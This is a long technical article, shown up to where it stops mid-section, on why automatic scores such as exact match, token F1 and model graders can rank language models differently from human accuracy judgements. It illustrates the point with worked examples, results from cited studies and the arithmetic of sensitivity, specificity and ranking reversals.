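# When automatic scores and human accuracy judgements disagree about language-model answers, and how to decide which to trust

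## Reference answers, overlap scores and human accuracy judgements

Researchers often measure what a language model knows by asking it questions that have short factual answers. They assemble a set of some thousands of questions, called a benchmark. With each question they store a reference answer, which can be a single answer or a list of acceptable ones. They then put the questions to several models, use a program to compare the replies with the reference answers, and rank the models by their average scores.

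People can also judge the same replies by checking whether each one is true, and their judgements do not always rank models in the same order as the automatic score. In a ranking reversal, model A gets a higher score than model B, but human judges find B more accurate. Anyone choosing between them then needs to know which ranking to trust. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the thing it is meant to measure. A score can be perfectly reproducible and still be poor evidence that one model is more accurate than another.

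### From copied spans to free answers

The usual scores come from reading-comprehension tests. Later benchmarks adopted the scoring rules of *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). For that test, crowdworkers read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles, wrote questions about them and highlighted the shortest span of text that answered each question. Other workers answered the test questions again, so that each had at least three human answers. Systems answered by selecting a span from the same paragraph rather than writing their own answer.

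Automatic marking was workable because systems and people copied their answers from the same passage. A correct answer mostly used the same words as the reference and tended to differ only in where it began and ended. Even so, when Rajpurkar and colleagues held out one worker's answer to each question and compared it with the others, only 77.0% matched exactly. Most mismatches came from including or leaving out an inessential phrase, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". The same answers scored 86.8% on a measure that gave partial credit for shared words.

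A chat model writes its own reply, often as a full sentence and often without a passage to draw from, so there is no fixed set of correct wordings. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about Beijing's former name. "Jicheng" is a good answer, but it is not among the reference answers.

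Researchers nevertheless kept using the older scores. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from conferences held between 2018 and 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part, while only 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. The review includes multiple choice and other kinds of task, so the 81.3% overstates how often exact matching is used to score free-form answers. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why models fail to recall facts, still reports the older scores alongside a model judge's verdicts.

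### Scoring an answer against a reference

**Exact match** gives an answer 1 if, after normalisation, it is identical to any of the reference answers, and 0 otherwise. Normalisation removes trivial differences by putting the text in lower case, deleting punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing repeated spaces. But some trivial differences remain. For example, Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, cite the question of whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, where the reference is "Napoleon's" and the answer "Napoleon" scores 0.

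**Containment** is looser than exact match, giving 1 if a reference answer appears anywhere inside the model's answer. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) used it for language models because their answers were too long for exact match. *LoraxBench* (2025), a test suite for 20 Indonesian languages, also uses it. Extra words don't lower the score, but a different word order can. For example, an answer that reads "September 8, 2010" does not contain the reference "8 September 2010".

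**Token F1** gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as bags of words (tokens), ignores their order, and counts the words they share:

precision = shared words ÷ words in the answer

recall = shared words ÷ words in the reference

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. If a question has several references, the program keeps the highest F1. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

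An example from Wang and colleagues' data illustrates the calculation. The question is where the greasers, a gang in S. E. Hinton's novel *The Outsiders*, live, and the reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Suppose one model answers "The greasers live on the East Side of Tulsa, Oklahoma", which is true, and another answers "Norman, Oklahoma", which is false.

Normalisation removes both instances of "the" from the true answer, leaving eight words. Two of the eight, "tulsa" and "oklahoma", are in the reference, so precision is 2/8 = 0.25. Both reference words are in the answer, so recall is 2/2 = 1. Token F1 is 2 × 0.25 × 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.4.

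The false answer has two words and shares one with the reference. Its precision and recall are both 1/2, and its token F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, so the model that named the wrong city gets the higher score.

| Answer | True? | Exact match | Containment | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulsa, Oklahoma | yes | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| The greasers live on the East Side of Tulsa, Oklahoma | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
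| Norman, Oklahoma | no | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Not Tulsa, Oklahoma, but Norman | no | 0 | 1 | 0.57 |

Containment scores the first three rows correctly but fails on the fourth, where the answer mentions the reference only to deny it. Token F1 penalises the long true answer for its extra words. For this reason, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a language model's verdicts in *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems*. Exact match, containment and token F1 are overlap scores, computed from the words or characters that the answer and reference share. ROUGE, a family of measures from research on summaries, is also an overlap score and counts shared words and word sequences.

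Embedding similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning in place of their words; BERTScore is the best-known version.

A **model grader** is a language model used to judge whether an answer is correct, usually with the reference answer provided. Wang and colleagues gave theirs the question, the references and the answer, and asked for a yes or no. The prompt in *LoraxBench* asks for a grade from 1 to 5, which leaves open what grade counts as correct. Model graders are useful when a correct answer is worded differently from the reference. In an example from *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), the reference is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model writes "the FBI". Token F1 is 0 because the two share no words, but any competent grader would mark the answer correct because both name the same agency.

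When a language model grades the answers, its own judgements need checking too. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes string matching as fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle, and model graders as flexible but non-deterministic and in need of calibration against people. Agreement with people also depends heavily on which model does the grading. In *VākQA* (2026), a benchmark of spoken questions in Telugu, exact match and F1 both correlated with human ratings at less than 0.5. A grader built on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 reached 0.81, and the 4-billion-parameter version only 0.57. The two methods can also be combined. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) sends only the answers that fail exact match to a model grader, and reports much the same result as grading every answer with the model.

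### Other quantities called F1

Papers also use the name F1 for at least two other measures, and a reader who confuses them will badly misread a results table. F1 is always the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but papers differ in what they count to calculate it.

When a question asks for a list, the score can count list items. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) splits the reference and the answer into items, pairs each item in one with the closest item in the other, and has a model grader mark each pair as correct or incorrect. Answer items with no match in the reference count as incorrect. If the reference lists three songs and a model names four, two of them right, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. This 0.57 reflects the facts the model found and the facts it invented, which the same figure in the last row of the table above does not. On 3,313 list items that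 people had also graded, the F1 from the model grader correlated at 0.965 with the F1 from the human marks.

F1 can also be used to evaluate an automatic measure. Wang and colleagues treat each measure as a classifier that predicts the human verdict. They tested exact match on answers from FiD, a system that retrieves passages and writes short answers from them. Annotators accepted 99.6% of the answers that exact match marked correct (precision), and exact match marked correct 85.4% of the answers that annotators accepted (recall), which gives an F1 of 92.0. This F1 measures how well exact match agrees with the annotators, while FiD's own exact-match score on those questions was 59.2.

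### Human judgements and the errors of a score

A human accuracy judgement is a person's verdict on whether an answer is factually correct, regardless of its style or length. It differs from a vote on which of two answers the reader prefers, and from a rating of how similar two answers are. Risch, Möller and colleagues (2021) collected similarity ratings in *Semantic Answer Similarity for Evaluating Question Answering Models*, using a scale on which "tens of thousands" and "40,000" get a middle score.

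Kamalloo and colleagues showed annotators only a question and an answer, without saying which model wrote the answer or whether it was a reference answer, and let them use a search engine. Wang and colleagues' annotators could see the reference answers and followed them even when a reference was factually wrong, so "correct" has a slightly different meaning in the two studies.

Once people have marked a set of answers, each automatic verdict falls into one of four cells. The figures below come from Wang and colleagues, who evaluated five systems' answers to questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark built from real Google queries. They scored FiD by exact match and the four language-model systems by containment.

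| | Annotators: correct | Annotators: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score accepts | 57.5% | 1.1% |
| Score rejects | 14.7% | 26.8% |

**Sensitivity** is the share of correct answers that the score accepts, here 57.5 ÷ (57.5 + 14.7), or about 80%. **Specificity** is the share of wrong answers that it rejects, here 26.8 ÷ (26.8 + 1.1), or about 96%. String matching in this test almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected about one correct answer in five. Both calculations assume that the annotators' verdicts are correct, which also needs testing.

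Both sensitivity and specificity are needed to describe a measure. The same study also tried BERTScore and a grader running on GPT-3.5, a 2022 model now outdated for this job. The published counts give a sensitivity of about 80% for all three methods, but specificities of 96% for string matching, 88% for the GPT-3.5 grader and 48% for BERTScore, which accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

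### Level and order

In the table above, 58.6% of the answers were correct by the automatic score and 72.2% by the annotators' judgement, so the score understates accuracy by nearly 14 points. That may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two models is better, because the models stay in the right order if the score understates both by about the same amount.

String matching can understate the accuracy of two systems by different amounts. Wang and colleagues found that all five of their systems were more accurate on Natural Questions than their string-matching scores indicated, by margins ranging from 9.7 points for FiD to 17.0 for GPT-4. Bing Chat led GPT-4 on both measures, by 65.4 to 61.8 on string matching and by 79.9 to 78.8 with the annotators. But FiD led ChatGPT-3.5 by 59.2 to 57.9 on string matching, while the annotators put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead by 73.0 to 68.9. These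 systems date from 2023 and their accuracy is now only of historical interest, but unequal margins can reverse the order of any pair of models.

A measure can also be mediocre at scoring single answers but good at ranking systems, since errors on individual answers may average out. On the text questions in *CUS-QA* (2025), a benchmark of local knowledge, system-level overlap scores correlated above 0.85 with human correctness judgements. The likely reason, according to the study, is that many of the answers were names, for which a string match is meaningful. On questions about images, the correlations fell sharply for every measure except the model grader. Ranking systems well on one kind of question is therefore weak evidence that a measure will do so on another.

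When model A scores higher but annotators judge model B more accurate, the disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is wrong, if either is. B may have lost points for correct answers worded differently from the references. The annotators may have accepted fluent but false answers from B. The references used for scoring or by the annotators may be wrong. If the two models are equally accurate, both rankings may be due to the choice of sample. Both measures may also be correct, if A's answers match the reference wording more closely and B gives more true answers.

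## Cases where scores and annotators rank models differently

Some of the best-documented ranking reversals date from 2023, when researchers began testing general-purpose language models alongside older question-answering systems. Those language models are long obsolete, and their scores don't help in choosing one now. But annotators checked every system's answers to the same questions, so readers can still compare how the automatic scores and the annotators ranked each pair of systems.

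### Long answers against short ones

Kamalloo and colleagues drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the Natural Questions test set and collected answers from twelve systems. Ten were specialised question-answering systems, which search Wikipedia for relevant passages and produce a short answer from them. The other two both used OpenAI's language model InstructGPT, without being given any passages. It was prompted with 64 example questions and their answers in one (few-shot) and with no examples in the other (zero-shot).

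| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 50.5 | 75.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 73.1 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 73.1 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 27.5 | 71.4 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 71.4 |
| RocketQAv2 with FiD | 49.8 | 58.7 | 70.1 |
| GAR+ with FiD | 50.8 | 59.7 | 69.4 |
| EviGen | 51.8 | 59.5 | 67.1 |
| Contriever with FiD | 46.5 | 55.9 | 66.5 |
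| ANCE+ with FiD | 48.2 | 55.9 | 65.8 |
| FiD | 47.8 | 55.4 | 64.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 58.8 |

Exact match ranked the two versions of InstructGPT last. The annotators ranked the few-shot version first, although its token F1 was below that of every specialised system. The zero-shot version scored 12.6% by exact match but 71.4% by the annotators' judgements, level with R2-D2, which exact match had ranked second. The sample does not explain the low exact-match scores, since the zero-shot and few-shot versions scored 14.6% and 29.9% on the full test set.

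The few-shot version beat FiD-KD and EMDR² by only 2.7 points, or about eight of the 301 questions. That is too few to settle first place without the statistical checks described later. Its 17-point lead over DPR, which had beaten it by 12 points on exact match, is much harder to dismiss.

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It takes the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Kamalloo and colleagues report a tau with the annotators' ranking of 0.23 for exact match and 0.37 for token F1.

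The twelve systems in the table above make 66 pairs. Exact match and the annotators agree on the order of 39 pairs and disagree on 24, and the other three are ties. InstructGPT appears in 17 of the 24 disagreements. Recomputing tau for the ten specialised systems alone gives 0.66 for exact match and about 0.85 for token F1. So the overlap scores ordered the older systems fairly well, and most of the disagreement came from the ranking of InstructGPT, a newer system that wrote its answers differently.

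Wang and colleagues used ten times as many items from Natural Questions (3,020) and found a milder problem. Only one of the ten pairs formed by their five systems changed order, the ChatGPT-3.5 and FiD pair described earlier. FiD led by 1.3 points (about 39 questions) on string matching but trailed by 4.1 points (about 124 questions) with the annotators. The paper's comment that the two rankings "diverge significantly" is too strong for a single swap. But the design had already removed much of the problem, because the language models' answers only had to contain a reference answer, while FiD's had to match one exactly. If every system had needed an exact match, the language models would probably have dropped much further.

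In *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024) gave four instruction-following models passages found by a search system and compared them with FiD on three benchmarks. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.6 by exact match and 9.8 by token F1, while FiD scored 46.6 and 53.9. When the team scored the same answers by recall alone, which ignores extra words, Llama 2 got 59.3 and FiD got 54.5, which moved Llama 2 from last of the five systems to first. GPT-3.5 also overtook FiD on recall on all three benchmarks.

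That reversal is between two automatic scores, and the human evidence for it is indirect. The annotators judged 1,200 answers from the four instruction-following models but none from FiD, so no human ranking includes both. Exact match missed most of these models' correct answers, accepting only 22% of the 961 that the annotators judged correct. Recall agreed best with the annotators across the 1,200 answers, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.47 for token F1 and 0.27 for exact match. But recall can favour longer answers, which have more chances to include the reference's words, and this helps the same models that overtook FiD. Adlakha and colleagues did not compare automatic rankings of the four models with a human ranking because they considered four models too few for a statistically significant result.

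### Reversals by model graders

A better measure can order most models as annotators do and still get an important pair wrong. Kamalloo and colleagues also tried BEM, a small classifier that Bulian's team had trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, and a model grader running on InstructGPT itself. BEM's ranking had a tau of 0.70 with the annotators' ranking, and the InstructGPT grader's had a tau of 0.75, both far higher than the taus for the overlap scores.

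BEM and the InstructGPT grader both ranked the two versions of InstructGPT in the wrong order. The annotators scored the few-shot version above the zero-shot version, 75.8 to 71.4. BEM scored the few-shot version lower, 59.5 to 63.5. The InstructGPT grader did too, 67.8 to 77.1, and ranked the zero-shot version first of all twelve systems. This happened mainly because both graders accepted some of the false details in the zero-shot version's longer answers. Exact match would have been a better guide for choosing between the two ways of prompting, because it ranked this pair correctly, though it got almost everything else about InstructGPT wrong.

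Automatic scores and annotators also ranked the two versions of InstructGPT differently on a second benchmark, CuratedTREC 2002. Kamalloo and colleagues tested seven systems on its 444 questions, whose reference answers are patterns that can each match several wordings. Pattern matching put the systems in the same order as the annotators did, except for the two InstructGPT versions. This was much closer agreement than exact match achieved on Natural Questions, though with fewer systems. The two graders again ranked the zero-shot version above the few-shot one, and the annotators again ranked them the other way round.

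One comparison on CuratedTREC is unreliable because it mixes two measures. The paper reports that human evaluation puts the two versions of InstructGPT 1.9 and 2.9 points above the best entry in the original 2002 contest. But that entry's score of 88.1% came from pattern matching, and the annotators judged only the seven newer systems. They scored those systems an average of 9.9 points higher than pattern matching did. If human evaluation had raised the 2002 entry's score by even a third as much, that entry would have come out ahead of both versions of InstructGPT.

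### Newer evidence

Researchers also use overlap scores to rank hallucination detectors, which estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong without using a reference answer. Testing a detector requires knowing which answers were wrong, and a common shortcut is to label an answer wrong if its ROUGE score against the reference is below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested six detectors with those labels and again with labels from a model grader, GPT-4o-mini.

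They measure a detector by its AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The results below are for Mistral 7B, a small open model, answering Natural Questions.

| Detector | AUROC with ROUGE labels | AUROC with grader labels |
|---|---|---|
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
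| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly, moves from fourth place to first. Perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, drops from third to fifth. The paper's headline figure, a fall of up to 45.9%, is perplexity's loss of 0.268 divided by the lower of its two scores. Most readers would expect the loss to be divided by the starting score, which gives a fall of 31%.

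Much of this disagreement is due to answer length. Mistral's answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE threshold whether or not they were true, and the eRank and Eigenscore values correlated strongly with answer length (0.80 and 0.89). So a detector could do well against the ROUGE labels by flagging long answers. When Janiak and colleagues repeated the sentences in the answers, the AUROC on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

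Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers, and the grader agreed with them far more than ROUGE did (0.72 against 0.14). But Janiak and colleagues chose those 200 to include many conflicts between ROUGE and the grader, so neither figure describes a typical batch of answers. The study shows convincingly that the order of the detectors depends on which labels are used, but it is weaker evidence that human labels would produce the same order as the grader's.

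Results are similar in Telugu, a less studied language. For the *VākQA* benchmark, five native speakers rated 400 answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 3 on a scale of 1 to 5. Exact match correlated with the average human rating at 0.37 and token F1 at 0.49, while the best model grader, Gemini, reached 0.86. For a question about which regions of India cyclones often hit, the reference answer is "the East coastal regions". A model that listed four states on that coast got 0 from both overlap scores.

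These correlations are across single answers, and the researchers did not publish a human ranking of the four models. The low figures for the overlap scores are therefore a warning that those scores could rank models differently from annotators, but they don't establish that this happened. The 0.86 also deserves some caution because a quarter of the answers came from Gemini, the model that was grading them, and the team refined the grading prompt to raise its correlation with human ratings without describing a separate set of ratings for the final test. On a larger set of 2,001 answers, replacing Gemini with the 12-billion-parameter Gemma as grader lowered 46% of the scores and raised 21%.

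### Cases of agreement

Wang and colleagues ran the same five systems on 1,938 quiz questions from a second benchmark, TriviaQA. This time, string matching and the annotators produced the same ranking.

| System | Natural Questions: matching | Natural Questions: annotators | TriviaQA: matching | TriviaQA: annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 65.4 | 79.9 | 81.6 | 89.6 |
| GPT-4 | 61.8 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 90.2 |
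| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 73.0 | 76.7 | 84.5 |
| FiD | 59.2 | 68.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.7 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 78.4 |

String matching still understated every system's accuracy on TriviaQA, but by nearly the same amount each time, between 7.4 and 8.1 points, compared with 9.7 to 17.0 on Natural Questions. Because the TriviaQA shortfalls were so similar, string matching ranked the systems in the same order as people did, including GPT-4 and Bing Chat, which were only about half a point apart on both measures. The paper says that none of the automatic methods ranked the five systems as people did, but its own results support this for string matching only on Natural Questions, not on TriviaQA.

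*CUS-QA*, the benchmark of local knowledge about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine, is a more recent case. Annotators judged five open models' answers to text questions, in the local language and in English. The figure of above 0.85 mentioned earlier is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores and the human accuracies follow a straight line. It was 0.93 for chrF, a score based on shared character sequences, and 0.92 for ROUGE-L.

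The Spearman correlation is the relevant figure for ranking because it uses only the order of the systems. It was lower than the Pearson correlation, at 0.87 for chrF, 0.83 for ROUGE-L and 0.73 for BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, was often 15 to 20 points ahead of the rest, and such a lead can raise a Pearson correlation even when the other models are out of order. With only five systems, swapping two neighbours lowers Spearman from 1 to 0.9. The averages may also be unreliable because the detailed results list the same automatic scores for the Ukrainian questions as for the Czech ones, which looks like a copying error.

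In the Czech and Slovak results, chrF and the annotators ranked the models in the same order on Slovak questions asked in Slovak, but not on Czech questions asked in English. On the latter, chrF put Llama 3.1 8B narrowly ahead of Llama 4 Scout, by 24.1 to 23.2, while the annotators accepted 29.4% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 37.0% of Llama 4 Scout's, a difference of about 40 questions out of 530. This disagreement occurs in a study that people could fairly cite as evidence that overlap scores work.

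chrF and BERTScore matched the annotators' rankings less well on questions about images. The average Spearman correlation was 0.55 for chrF and negative for BERTScore, though the best model grader still matched the annotators' order perfectly. On Czech image questions asked in Czech, chrF gave 11.6 to Maya and 9.1 to Llama 3.2 11B, but the annotators accepted 0.9% of Maya's answers and 9.7% of Llama's. Only 1.8% of Llama's answers also passed a check for good grammar and the right language, so Llama may often have given the right answer in the wrong language, which earns little credit from chrF because it compares characters.

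Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran found the closest agreement in *ListQA*, using an F1 score based on the list items a model grader accepts, not on shared words. Across 571 answers by three models to roughly 200 questions, this score had a correlation of 0.965 with human F1 and a Spearman correlation of 0.956. Agreement was similar across the three models and across question types, which suggests that the score does not favour one model over another.

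But the correlation is again across answers, and the human check covers only three models, which gives three pairs to compare. The benchmark ranks 34 models, and its top five without extended reasoning score between 33.7 and 36.5. The human check is good evidence that the score measures what it should, but it cannot confirm the order of models with such close scores.

### Why some rankings survive

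The two groups differ most clearly in whether the systems answer in the same style. The ten specialised systems of Kamalloo and colleagues all gave short answers, and token F1 ranked them much as people did. Adding a language model with a different writing style lowered the correlation to 0.37. The effect depends on how a model writes, not on what kind of model it is. For example, Flan-T5, one of the four instruction-following models that Adlakha and colleagues tested, had seen training questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It scored 41.2 by exact match on Natural Questions, close to FiD, and came first on HotpotQA by exact match, token F1 and recall.

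Janiak and colleagues came close to testing this directly by putting five worked examples in the prompt to show the models what form an answer should take. With Llama 3.1 8B, switching from ROUGE labels to grader labels lowered eRank's AUROC by 16.7% without the examples and by only 4.2% with them. But with Mistral, even with the examples, semantic entropy still ranked last of five detectors by the ROUGE labels and first by the grader's.

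The type of answer also matters. The many names among the answers to the text questions in *CUS-QA* probably helped overlap scores agree with annotators, and names may also help explain why there was less disagreement on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions. But names cannot be the whole explanation, because scores and annotators agreed much less on how to rank models on the image questions in *CUS-QA*, even though the reference answers are about as short as those to the text questions and many are also names.

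Third, scores and annotators are more likely to rank two models differently when the models' scores are close. Among the ten specialised systems, exact match and the annotators disagreed on the order of seven pairs, and the exact-match lead in those pairs was never larger than 2.0 points, or six questions. The swap that Wang and colleagues found involved a lead of 1.3 points, and the swap between the two Llama models in *CUS-QA* involved a lead of 0.9 points on chrF. Where the gaps were wide, as between Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller models, the overlap scores usually gave the same order as the annotators.

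However, a wide gap in automatic scores is reassuring only when the models write in similar styles. EviGen, one of the specialised systems, beat zero-shot InstructGPT by 39.2 points on exact match, but the annotators judged InstructGPT more accurate by 4.3 points.

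## How automatic scores err, and when their errors reverse a ranking

EviGen beat zero-shot InstructGPT by 39 points on exact match mostly because its answers were shorter. Extra words also lower token F1, and the size of the drop can be calculated.

### How length lowers token F1

Suppose the reference answer has r words, and a model gives a correct answer of m words that contains all of them. (Both counts are after normalisation, so articles don't matter.) The answer and the reference share r words, which gives:

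precision = r ÷ m

recall = r ÷ r = 1

token F1 = 2 × (r ÷ m) ÷ (r ÷ m + 1) = 2r ÷ (m + r)

The table shows this for references of one, two and four words. Every answer in it is correct.

| Words in the answer | One-word reference | Two-word reference | Four-word reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
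| 50 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

A correct answer's score depends only on the ratio of its length to the reference's. A correct answer three times as long as its reference scores 0.5, the same as "Norman, Oklahoma" scored for naming the wrong city, and a longer one scores less. The penalty is larger when the reference is short. An eight-word sentence that correctly gives a year scores 0.22, while one that correctly gives a four-word title scores 0.67.

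On a benchmark where every reference has two words, a model that answers every question correctly in 20 words would get a token F1 of 0.18. A model that gives bare answers would score higher by getting just 19% of the questions right, even if its wrong answers scored zero.

Real answers can be long enough for this to matter. In Adlakha and colleagues' study, Llama 2 had a recall of 59.3 and a token F1 of 9.8. If each of its answers contained either the whole reference or none of it, those scores would fit answers about eleven times as long as the references.

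The formula also gives the best-case score. If a correct answer uses only k of the reference's words, its token F1 drops to 2k ÷ (m + r), which is zero if it uses none of them.

### The correct answers that exact match rejects

Length is one of several reasons why a correct answer fails to match. Kamalloo and colleagues found 493 answers that their annotators accepted but exact match rejected, out of 1,490 distinct answers from the twelve systems. They sorted the 493 by the reason for the mismatch.

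| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, different words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" and "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| Question with several right answers | 20.6% | The US Postal Service as an example of a government monopoly, missing from the references |
| Different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" for when the US flag gained its 50th star |
| Ambiguous question or wrong reference | 14% | "K'iche" as the reference for Mexico's largest ethnic group, where "Mestizos" is correct |
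| Same quantity in different figures | not stated | "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees" |

The four published shares already add up to 99.9%, so either the last class is tiny or the classes overlap slightly.

The largest class contains several kinds of answer. Those that add or drop an inessential word, such as "ordinary citizens" for "citizens", make up 11.4% of the 493. Another 10.1% are sentences that contain the reference, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference is "1995", and 9.3% are other forms of a name. The rest of the class includes synonyms and differences in punctuation.

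Containment would accept the sentences and some of the answers with added words that exact match rejected, but it would still reject most of the 493. The 10.1% may understate how often extra words contributed to a rejection, because Kamalloo and colleagues classified a long answer only by the part that answered the question.

Automatic graders recover many more correct answers. Of the 493 answers, the BEM classifier still rejected 217, the InstructGPT grader 149 and a GPT-4 grader 137. All three handled rewording and different levels of detail well. But on questions with several right answers, the two GPT graders still rejected about half of the correct ones, and on ambiguous questions and wrong references all three did hardly better than exact match. A grader given only the reference must use its own knowledge to recognise that the Postal Service is another good example.

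*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several model graders cannot remove an error that they share, such as low marks for correct answers that the references omit.

These counts pool the answers of all twelve systems, so they don't show whether exact match is harsher on some models than on others.

### The arithmetic of a reversal

Let t be a model's true accuracy, s the sensitivity of the score and c its specificity, all written as fractions. A share t of the model's answers is correct, and the score accepts a fraction s of those. The remaining 1 − t are wrong, and the score accepts a fraction 1 − c of those. So:

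expected score = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − c)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this equation to work out whether a score is too high or too low. An imperfect score equals the true accuracy, t, only when t = (1 − c) ÷ (2 − s − c). It overstates the accuracy of models below that point and understates the accuracy of models above it. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, that point is 0.75. With the rates from Wang and colleagues' annotations for string matching, it is about 0.16, which is why string matching understated the accuracy of every system in their study. A later section explains how to use the same equation to correct a score when its error rates are known.

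Now compare two models, and suppose the score has the same sensitivity and specificity for both. Subtracting one expected score from the other leaves:

gap in score = (s + c − 1) × gap in true accuracy

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Balanced Accuracy* and point out that s + c − 1 is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. J is below 1 for any imperfect score, so the gap shrinks, but the better model still has the higher expected score as long as J is above 0. If J is 0, the expected score is the same whatever the model's accuracy, and if J is below 0, the expected ranking reverses.

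In Wang and colleagues' data, J is about 0.76 for string matching and 0.28 for BERTScore, so a true lead of five points would appear as 3.8 points on string matching and 1.4 on BERTScore. The better system would lead on both, but chance variation in the choice of questions could easily hide a lead of 1.4 points.

Equal error rates are a strong assumption that often fails when two models write differently. In an invented example, model A is terse, model B is verbose, and the score rejects many of B's correct answers because of their wording.

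| | Model A (terse) | Model B (verbose) |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity of the score | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Specificity of the score | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers accepted | 0.594 | 0.438 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| Expected score | 0.611 | 0.452 |

B is seven points more accurate but scores 16 points lower. These are expected values, so a larger benchmark would only make people more confident in the wrong ranking.

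A difference in sensitivity much smaller than 30 points can reverse the ranking. With equal specificity, A outscores B whenever A's accuracy times A's J is greater than B's accuracy times B's J. In this example, that happens when the sensitivity for B falls below about 0.82, so a difference of about eight points in sensitivity is enough to cancel B's true lead of seven points.

Uneven specificity can also reverse a ranking, but it has less effect when models are accurate, because they give few wrong answers that could be marked correct. At a true accuracy of 0.7, a ten-point change in sensitivity moves the score by seven points, while a ten-point change in specificity moves it by three.

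*BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, calls leniency a preferable bias for ranking models. Its model grader's most common error was to accept points that human reviewers rejected. If the grader is equally lenient with every model, leniency has no advantage over strictness, because losing a percentage point of specificity shrinks the measured gap between models exactly as much as losing a percentage point of sensitivity. If the grader's error rates differ between models, leniency is preferable only for models that get most of their answers right.

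Collot and colleagues recommend choosing a grader by its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because this puts graders in the same order as J does. In 75.2% of their 100,000 simulated cases, this rule picked the grader that best ranked five models, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy and 61.7% for F1. But each simulated grader had the same error rates for all five models, so the simulation did not cover graders whose error rates vary with a model's style. Checking for such variation requires labelled answers from several models, which Collot and colleagues also advise.

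### Early model graders were uneven

Early model graders were often less fair than string matching to models that write in full sentences, even though their ability to recognise paraphrases should make them fairer. For each system, Wang and colleagues measured how often each evaluator agreed with the annotators on Natural Questions. The last row is for a second annotator, who judged 500 of each system's answers.

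| Evaluator | FiD | GPT-3.5 | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bing Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String matching | 89.7% | 84.8% | 80.3% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| BERTScore | 75.1% | 69.5% | 72.8% | 76.0% | 67.5% |
| GPT-3.5 grader | 93.6% | 84.1% | 82.2% | 80.9% | 69.5% |
| Second annotator | 96.3% | 96.8% | 95.6% | 96.6% | 95.5% |

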